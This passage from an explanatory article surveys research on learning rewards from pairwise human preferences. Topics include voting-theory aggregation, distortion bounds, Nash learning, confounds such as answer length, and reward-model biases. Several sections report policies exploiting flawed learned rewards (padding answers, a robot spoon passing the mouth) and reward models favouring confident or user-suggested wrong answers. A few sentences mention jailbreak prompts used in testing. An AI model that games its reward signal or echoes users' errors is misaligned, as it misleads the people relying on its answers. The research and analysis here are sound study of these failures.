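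For the example of the robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, let Φ be minus the number of steps left, with γ = 1. After shaping, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, which are the optimal advantages from the earlier discussion of regret. Shaping doesn't change the difference in total reward between two complete episodes that start in the same place, so a judge who compares them gives the same answers with either reward.

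*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying every episode's total reward by a positive number and adding a constant.

The changes that leave the data the same depend on what the judge compares and on how the judge errs.

| Items compared | Errors | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
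|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | Logistic | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete episodes | Logistic | Shaping, rewards for unreachable steps |
| Clips of any length | None | Scaling, rewards for impossible steps and, in some tasks, any change that preserves zero and the order of the step rewards |
| Complete episodes | None | Scaling, shaping, rewards for unreachable steps, and possibly others |
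| Gambles over complete episodes | None | Scaling, shaping, rewards for unreachable steps |

(For complete episodes and gambles, Φ has to be the same in every starting situation.)

If the judge's errors are logistic, comparisons of clips determine the reward almost completely. Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, including an empty clip with a total reward of 0, so the judge can in effect say whether a step is better than nothing. This fixes the reward's zero point, which is impossible when both clips have the same length. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the judge's noise level is known, which fixes the reward's scale.

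Scaling, shaping and changes to unreachable steps never alter which policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that most of this ambiguity is harmless when finding the optimal policy for the same environment. Their main exception is noise-free comparisons in environments that involve chance, as in the gamble with a win worth 9 or 11.

Noise-free comparisons can also fail when outcomes involve no chance, if the clips are too short. In an example of the kind Knox and colleagues construct, a robot can leave a building by jumping out of a window, for a reward of −10, or by taking the stairs, which takes two steps. The stairs are better if the reward for each step is −4, but the window is better if it is −6. A judge who compares single steps prefers either step on the stairs to the jump in both cases, so the data are the same. A single comparison of the complete routes would show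 which is better.

Skalse and colleagues' fairly reassuring conclusion doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. An optimal policy takes the best action in every situation, so it never has to trade a better answer to one prompt for a better answer to another. A language model may have to, because its capacity is limited and the penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. The scale of the reward also matters with a penalty, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. Skalse and colleagues note that real training often doesn't find an optimal policy, so it may be safer to preserve the order of all policies, not just the best one.

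The ambiguity can also be harmful in a new environment. Steps that were unreachable when the judge made the comparisons may become reachable, and the data put no limit on their rewards.

### Learning from similar pairs

The best reply to the problem of single labels is that a reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so labels on similar pairs can substitute for repeated labels on one pair.

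Suppose a judge sees 100 different pairs, each with one accurate response and one that contains a factual error but is otherwise just as good. The judge labels each pair once and picks the accurate response 88 times. A model with a separate reward for every response would push all 100 reward gaps towards infinity, and 12 of them would favor the inaccurate response. A model with a single shared penalty for factual errors would estimate that penalty at 2.0, the same as if the judge had compared one pair 100 times and picked the accurate response 88 times.

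Sharing parameters can help even if the judge never errs, as long as the pairs involve trade-offs. If the judge accepts a factual error only when the response is at least three points clearer on some scale, an error must lower the reward about as much as three points of clarity raise it. Clips in control tasks provide similar information, because a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards of many steps. The synthetic judge in the 2017 robot experiments never made a mistake, yet rewards fitted to its choices trained good policies, so the gaps between fitted rewards were evidently usable, whether or not they were accurate.

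*ResponseRank* measured accuracy more directly, by using artificial items with known utilities and correlating the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between them. A correlation of 0 means that a model has learned nothing about the size of the gaps, and 1 is ideal. A standard Bradley-Terry model, trained only on choices, scored lower than a model that also learned from simulated response times.

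However, when the researchers shuffled the response times so that they no longer matched the comparisons, the second model's correlation fell but stayed above zero. The choices were then its only useful information, so they must have conveyed something about distance. This evidence is limited because the judges were simulated and the network was small. *ResponseRank* also describes inferring strength from choices alone as difficult when each comparison appears only once, as in most large datasets.

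Sharing parameters doesn't help a reward model distinguish obvious differences from important ones. If a judge rejects 99% of responses with a spelling error and 99% of responses with dangerous advice, a network that learns both rates accurately will still give both flaws a reward gap of 4.6. Sharing parameters may even introduce new errors by treating different cases as similar. A wrong number looks much the same in a quiz answer as in a drug dose, and a network that learns one penalty for wrong numbers will make it too large for the quiz or too small for the dose.

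A developer can check part of the inference by showing the judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Where the model predicts a choice rate of 88%, the judge should pick the favoured response about 88% of the time. But a model could pass this test and still be wrong about how strong the preferences are. To find out whether a gap of 4 is worth two gaps of 2, the developer would have to ask the judge to choose between the one larger improvement and the two smaller ones.

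## What is lost when choices from many people and prompts are pooled?

Suppose response A is worth 0.1 more than response B to 60% of people, and B is worth 1.0 more than A to the other 40%. If everyone always picks the response worth more to them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives it the higher reward. But B is worth more on average, by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

If one person compares the same two responses many times and picks A 60% of the time, that person is probably close to indifferent. If many people answer once each, a 60% rate may mean that nobody is indifferent. The reward model is trained on the same data in both cases and learns the same reward gap of 0.4.

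People's errors can help here. If they follow the logistic curve, A's supporters pick A only 52% of the time, because they barely care, while B's supporters pick B 73% of the time. B then wins 58% of all comparisons, which is the right result. The result can be wrong when people choose consistently even between options they value almost equally. In this example, A takes the lead once its supporters pick it more than about 83% of the time.

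### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, the hidden context is income. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers, who mostly have high incomes, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is a small gain for the majority and a serious loss for students who need the grant to afford college.

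The hidden context behind a choice is most obviously the judge's identity, but it can also include the day of the week or the criterion the judge had in mind. Some disagreements come from carelessness, as when a judge overlooks a factual error, and more labels will average these out. Others come from values, since people may disagree about how blunt a medical answer should be even after reading both versions carefully. More labels will then only give a more precise estimate of how many judges are on each side, and the result depends on whom the developer hired. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a policy trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

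Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the implicit rule is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. If every pair appears equally often, an option's Borda count is its average win rate:

Borda(A) = average of P(A over X) across all other options X

If a fitted model predicts fewer wins for A than A actually had, raising A's reward lowers the loss. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins therefore match its actual wins. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins, so the rewards rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

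The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real reward models share parameters between responses, so they follow the rule only approximately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a weighted sum of features can't always reproduce the Borda count.

If judges make no errors, A's Borda count can also be calculated as the share of the other options that each person likes less than A, averaged over everyone. A student who badly needs the Pell Grant information can do no more than rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this limit on the influence of extreme preferences isn't always bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

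The Borda count gives the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent random noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The two orders can differ when people disagree much more about some options than others, as with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from errorless comparisons with hidden context.

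### An example with five voters

The option that most people put first can also lose under the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across all five people's pairwise choices, red gets 7 wins, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people rank blue first.

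Blue is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options. But choosing red isn't necessarily a mistake. If the three people who rank blue first like red nearly as much, and the other two hate blue, red is better on average. We can't tell from the rankings whether this is so.

Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. A developer can therefore change which response gets the highest reward by adding one that nobody ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness, sensitivity to near-copies of an option, among the voting problems that carry over to AI training.

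Judges can also gain by lying. If two of blue's three supporters claim to like green more than red, red falls to 5 wins, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the other a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Training raises the chance that a score drawn from the preferred response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the response, and collecting more data won't necessarily narrow it.

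The team tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, judges picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they picked the less harmful one. The reward model was given no information about which criterion the judge had used. For each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the team then paired a safe response with a harmful one.

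| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probabilities | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probabilities, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

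The cautious versions score each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution of possible scores. Without this caution, the new models gave harmful responses the higher score more often than the standard model did.

The hidden context showed up in the distributions. In the bell-curve model, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness, but 53% when it covered both.

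This experiment tested how reward models score existing responses. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores, so we don't know whether such a chatbot would have resisted jailbreaks. Caution also isn't always the right reaction to disagreement. It lowers the score of responses that some people find dangerous, but it can also lower the score of advice that a minority badly needs.

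### How much average utility can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with distortion, a ratio from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility a method's policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

A common argument for judging by average utility relies on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), the theorem shows that if individuals and society both follow the usual axioms for choices between gambles, and society treats people symmetrically, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Adding utilities requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale, which is controversial. Gölz and colleagues assume that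 everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

Each person in their model has their own utilities and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number β. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, but it works the opposite way from the temperature in the earlier ranking model, since a higher β means fewer errors. It sets how reliably someone picks an option worth 1 to them over an option worth 0. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

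(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For large β, this is about β/2.

| β | Errors when comparing a 1 with a 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable judges make the guarantees worse, because their errors carry less information about how strong their preferences are.

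The loss occurs because the sigmoid, the S-shaped logistic curve that relates the difference in utility to the chance of choosing A, flattens as the difference grows. If the curve were a straight line, we could read differences in average utility directly from average vote shares. With β at 4.6, someone who likes A better by 0.1 picks it 61% of the time, and someone who likes it better by 1.0 picks it 99% of the time. The second preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the vote only about four times as far from 50%.

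The proof of the lower bound uses this flattening to hide the best option. Suppose about 19% of people value one special option at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel, so every option beats every other half the time. The special option has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but a method that uses only these comparisons has to guess which option is best. With many options, it will almost always miss the special one.

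If each person answered several comparisons, a method could look for patterns in their answers, such as a strong preference for one option and indifference between the rest. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to several answers per person, but only for methods that rarely choose an option that loses a majority vote against each of the others. Standard reward learning is one of these methods.

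### Standard reward learning and Nash learning

If the policy is free to move far from the starting model, standard reward learning chooses the option with the highest Borda count. For large β, its distortion is between about β and about β²/4. But developers usually keep the policy close to the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This example, with β = 4.6, follows their construction.

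| Option | Value to 95% of people | Value to the other 5% | Average value | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.8% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | |

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons involve C. B then gets a higher reward than A because it beats C slightly more often than A does. This does no harm if the policy can produce C, which has the highest reward. But if the starting model hardly ever produces C and the policy has to stay close to the starting model, the policy is effectively choosing between A and B. Training favours B, although A is nearly four times as good on average and would win 68% of direct comparisons with B. When the two options in a pair aren't sampled independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed β.

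Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues developed, avoids ranking A and B by how they did against C. It doesn't give each response a score. Instead, it uses estimates of how often each response beats each other response, and treats training as a game:

1. Two policies each produce a response to the same prompt.
2. A policy's payoff is its chance of winning the comparison minus its chance of losing.
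3. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time on average.

The result of Nash learning is called a maximal lottery in voting theory, because it may be a random mix of options. If only A and B were available, Nash learning would pick A, because A beats B in direct comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion is never higher than the lower bound in the table above, so no method can guarantee less from one comparison per person. The proof replaces the sigmoid with straight lines. Write U for average utility and s for the slope of the line from the middle of the curve to its value at the largest possible gap, so s = [1 / (1 + e^−β) − ½] / β. For any two policies X and Y,

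P(X over Y) − ½ ≤ β × [U(X)/4 − s × U(Y)]

Let X be the Nash policy and Y the allowed policy with the highest average utility. X wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least 0. U(Y)/U(X) is therefore at most 1/(4s), which equals the lower bound. This holds for any way of sampling the pairs and any limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model.

However, Nash learning doesn't recover how strong preferences are. In the opening example, with voters who make no errors, it also chooses A, because A beats B 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some links between voting theory and alternatives such as Nash learning come from preprints and aren't settled practice.

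*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) replies to the exponential result and shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original paper. It analyses reward learning with clipped rewards, where the developer caps extreme values, and attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model produces. In the example, most comparisons involved C, which the starting model almost never wrote. If the two distributions match, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as with Nash learning. In a representative case where they differ, it grows with β times a logarithmic measure of the mismatch.

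This is a fairly strong defence of the usual method, because a developer can control the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses. The mismatch also makes it risky to reuse old preference data for a new model that writes very differently.

The Borda result also applies to chatbot leaderboards. Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes, so Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked chatbot may not be the most useful on average. They are also concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, because the results can depend heavily on which chatbots are compared with each other.

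### When prompts take the place of voters

Pooling can lose information even when one person provides all the labels. A language model can't learn a separate strategy for every prompt, so prompts it can't tell apart have to share one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats these prompts as voters and the strategies as candidates.

Their simplest example has three prompts that the model can't distinguish, and three strategies. These utilities fit the totals they give.

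| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

A strategy gets two Borda points for each prompt where it does best and one for each where it comes second. A has the most points, so standard training picks it. Nash learning would also pick A, because A beats C on two of the three prompts. But C, a compromise that never comes first, has the highest total value. If C were worth only 0.1 on prompt 3, its total would be 1.9 and A would be the best choice. Every comparison would still come out the same, so no method that uses only the comparisons can tell the two cases apart.

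The trade-off between prompts is the same kind that Whitfill and Slocum used for their single-judge theorem. Zhao and colleagues also calculate how large the loss can get. In their model, pretraining gives a language model m strategies, and later training only changes which strategy it applies to which prompts. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, some set of utilities makes the trained model fall short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even if the judge never errs, comparisons are unlimited and the method can request new ones as it learns.

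The main assumption is that prompts far outnumber both strategies and internal categories for sorting prompts. The proof groups prompts that the model treats almost identically, then constructs utilities that require a different strategy in each group.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so four times as many strategies double it. This is only a growth rate, so we can't conclude that a model with 100 strategies loses a factor of ten. Nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real language model, and we also don't know whether the utilities in real tasks resemble those in the proof.

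Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for judges whose errors follow a Bradley-Terry model, where the loss can grow in proportion to m. But they use a different form of the model from the one in reward learning:

P(A over B) = u(A) / [u(A) + u(B)]

Here u is a response's utility, and the choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the two utilities. A judge picks a response worth 0.9 over one worth 0.3 in 75% of comparisons, and picks a response worth 0.03 over one worth 0.01 equally often, although the first improvement is 30 times as large. Under the usual form, which uses the difference in utility, the two error rates would differ. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on errors of an unknown shape, but it doesn't apply if the errors are logistic in utility.

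According to Zhao and colleagues, a small number of numerical judgements would in theory fix most of the problem. They cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant if the number of these judgements grows with the square of log m.

### Does preference data discourage backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues argue that good reasoning habits are often compromise candidates. Backtracking, in which a model questions a step and tries another approach, rescues some answers but wastes time when the original step was right. The team used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's solutions to reasoning problems, and most of it served no purpose. Since the model can't reliably detect its own mistakes, it has to either backtrack too often or miss some errors.

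To test how a judge would treat backtracking, the researchers took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for a human annotator and preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases, both with the detailed labelling instructions from InstructGPT and with a short instruction to pick the better response.

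This experiment is weak evidence that preference data suppresses backtracking. The judge was a language model, and it may have reacted to the length of the answers. The researchers kept only correct answers, which excluded the cases where backtracking helps, and they didn't train a model on the resulting preferences.

Their explanation is still plausible. Suppose a direct strategy gets 70% of questions right and a backtracking strategy gets 90%, with independent mistakes. The judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and prefers the direct answer if both are right or both are wrong. Backtracking then wins only when it is right and the direct answer is wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time. Preference data would favour the direct strategy, although it makes three times as many mistakes. On harder questions, where the direct strategy is right only 40% of the time and backtracking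 is still right 90% of the time, backtracking would win 54% of comparisons.

Whether comparisons discourage backtracking therefore depends on how hard the questions are and how much judges dislike detours. A developer could also tell judges not to penalise detours, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but this works only if the developer already knows which habit to protect. Another option is to avoid the problem by training on outcomes that a program can check.

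### Preferences that go in circles

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

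Suppose pooled choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 67% of the time. No single score per response can represent this cycle, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. More data won't improve the prediction. Nash learning can represent the cycle and would produce each response a third of the time.

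Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that, with only three judges, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses matters little if a majority prefers some other response to all of them.

Their own argument is more favourable to standard training. They prove that a reward model fitted to the usual one label per pair gives its highest score to the response that beats every other, if one exists. When a pair has several labels, they recommend replacing those labels with the majority's choice. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats by majority. In the colour example, blue beats two colours and red beats one, so blue wins.

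Replacing several labels on a pair with the majority's choice protects majorities, since a single label on a pair with a 60–40 split will record the minority's choice 40% of the time. But it can move the result further from average utility, because it removes the difference between a 51% and a 99% majority, along with the errors that let B win in the opening example.

### Does knowing who answered help?

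In the opening example, a developer who knew which people preferred A could give A to them and B to everyone else. On average, this is 0.06 better than giving everyone B and 0.40 better than giving everyone A. The developer doesn't need to know how strong anyone's preference is.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that learns a policy for each of several overlapping groups, such as age groups and parents. Each person answers one comparison, and the method updates the policy of every group they belong to. A new user gets a weighted mix of their groups' policies. With enough data, the method gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to produce, the group's distortion approaches 1,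 the best possible value.

One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. It generated one errorless comparison per person from these ratings and measured the results on held-out ratings. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The table gives the distortion for whichever group did worst.

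| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With errorless comparisons, the worst-case bound is infinite. Yet the group that Nash learning served worst got 1/1.28, or 78%, of the utility that the best single policy would have given it. This supports the reply that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to typical cases, at least for coffee and one question about the sky. The test didn't include standard reward learning.

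On the coffee ratings, both methods that trained one policy for everyone raised average utility in the population but left several groups worse off than no training at all. The policy that used groups still did better when the simulated judges made errors. With β at 4, its distortion was 1.09 on the coffee ratings and 1.06 on the simulated ratings, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning.

The researchers chose the groups after examining a separate sample of the ratings, partly to include groups whose tastes differed from the average. A developer who records age but not income would still miss the students who need the Pell Grant. Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to make a dangerous chemical. For these, a developer who knows who answered can see who disagrees, but someone still has to decide how much weight each side gets.

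## What does a choice leave unsaid about reasons and absolute quality?

Even if a developer knows who picked a response, the label doesn't show why they picked it or whether they thought it was any good. It can also reflect only what they were able to see. A score out of ten would show how good they thought the response was, but the other two limits would affect almost any human judgement.

### Which feature earned the choice?

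Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, the winning answer has one more correct fact than the loser and is also 100 words longer. Write the reward as

reward = a × (correct facts) + b × (hundreds of words)

The winner then leads by a + b in every pair. If judges pick the better answer 88% of the time, the fit gives a + b = 2. Setting a = 2 and b = 0 predicts the choices exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 2, but the two versions reward a policy differently when it trains on them. If b = 2, the policy can gain 2 points by adding 100 words of padding, which is usually easier than finding another fact.

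In real data, some long answers lose, and with enough of these exceptions a fit can separate a from b. But if judges choose long answers because length looks like effort, a positive b describes their choices accurately, and more labels won't show whether they would stand by that reason if someone pointed it out.

If judges declare a tie between a short answer and a long one with the same facts, b must be close to zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a result by Moya and colleagues (2026) on direct preference optimization. They traced a model's reliance on irrelevant features to two properties of the data: how much more of the feature the chosen responses have on average than the rejected ones, and how strongly the feature correlates with those that matter. Training on ties reduced this reliance. An interface that forces judges to choose can't collect ties.

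### The robot that fed the back of the head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to get a mix of good and bad runs. A program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of runs per task. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

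| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave these failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the training algorithm had optimized the reward correctly and the error was in the reward itself.

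In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the runs in the data approached from the front, where the signed difference in position shrinks as the spoon gets closer, so the reward model learned that a lower signed difference is better. The difference becomes negative behind the head, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and kept going. In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin, partly because high speed correlated slightly with high reward in the data.

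Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds made the reaching arm far more successful. It didn't help with the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had used it in the wrong way.

The data had too few runs with the spoon behind the head, and this was a bigger problem than the binary labels. If the program had scored each run instead, the signed difference would still have tracked the scores on nearly every run. Collecting new labels as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues do, should help, since the judge would soon see a run with the spoon behind the head and reject it.

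### Length in language models

Length is the best-studied confound in language models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. To measure how much of the reward gain came from longer answers, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length.

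| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost all of the extra reward came from this increase in length.

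The win rates come from simulated judges built on OpenAI's models, and these judges may themselves favour length. But that bias can't fully explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, it won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones the length formula produced. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may have kept the policy from padding its answers with nonsense and forced it to lengthen them in more useful ways. Length can be a fair sign of how informative an answer is.

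Labelers preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, yet among several answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72. The researchers found that the reward model had learned little from most pairs, and that its few confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer.

Removing pairs until length was balanced had mixed results. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack Exchange, it disappeared with a smaller loss of accuracy, and the resulting policy beat the standard one 57% of the time with much shorter answers. Results were more even after adding pairs in which a rejected answer is preferred to a good answer to a different question, which rewards relevance. The correlation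 with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

### Current reward models

Developers have known for years that reward models can favor longer answers, and some have now overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field at the time. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer. Padding shouldn't affect whether the correct answer scores higher. The oldest model was at chance when the answers were of similar length and did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with padding, so they could score a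 short wrong answer above a long correct one.

The same study found three other biases:

- Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when the answer sounded certain.
- If the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.
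- Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

The hedging and user-suggestion tests each add one thing to otherwise identical text, so they are better evidence than the writing-style result, which is a correlation across existing responses. None of the results shows where the biases came from. Confounded labels are one plausible source, since confident answers are often correct, but a reward model could also keep a bias from the language model it started as.

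Fein and colleagues reduced the length and certainty biases by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. The same method didn't work for agreement with the user, because every version that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback.

Correcting one feature can also make a policy exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which has the same two lead authors, describes training a small Llama model against one of these reward models with a length penalty. At the strongest setting, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, the same training barely changed accuracy or confidence. One likely reason is that hedges take up words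 and reward models already penalize them, so they were the easiest thing to cut. The experiment covered only one small policy and one reward model, but it included four runs per setting.

Test data can hide this because they often share the confound. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark in the HelpSteer2-Preference study, for surface cues that separate chosen responses from rejected ones. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the ten strongest cues were unrelated to wording, and length and formatting dominated. A model can therefore score well on that subset by relying on length and formatting instead of judging quality.

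A stricter test uses pairs in which style and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from Arena votes by keeping pairs where people rejected a response at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and with at least as much formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models perform close to chance on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a similar benchmark.

Scores alone don't show a judge's reasons either. If a judge gives a long, accurate answer 9 and a short, vague one 4, a developer can't tell how much length and accuracy each affected the scores. To separate them, the developer needs responses in which length and accuracy vary independently, or a judge who states the reason.

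### Two bad answers look like two good ones

Failing to record absolute quality is a flaw specific to comparisons. Suppose a judge compares two answers to each of two prompts, and could have rated each answer out of 10. The choices record which answer the judge preferred for each prompt, but not how good either answer was.

| Prompt | Answer | Judge's rating | Learned reward, version 1 | Learned reward, version 2 |
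|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain photosynthesis | A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Explain photosynthesis | B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Give a drug dose for a toddler | C | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Give a drug dose for a toddler | D | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Both dose answers are dangerous, but C is slightly less wrong than D. The labels record only that A beat B and C beat D. The two versions of the reward fit these labels equally well, although version 2 scores a dangerous dose above a good explanation. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

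The cause is the shift invariance described at the start, applied to each prompt separately. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x, and add any amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x, A) + b(x)] − [r(x, B) + b(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

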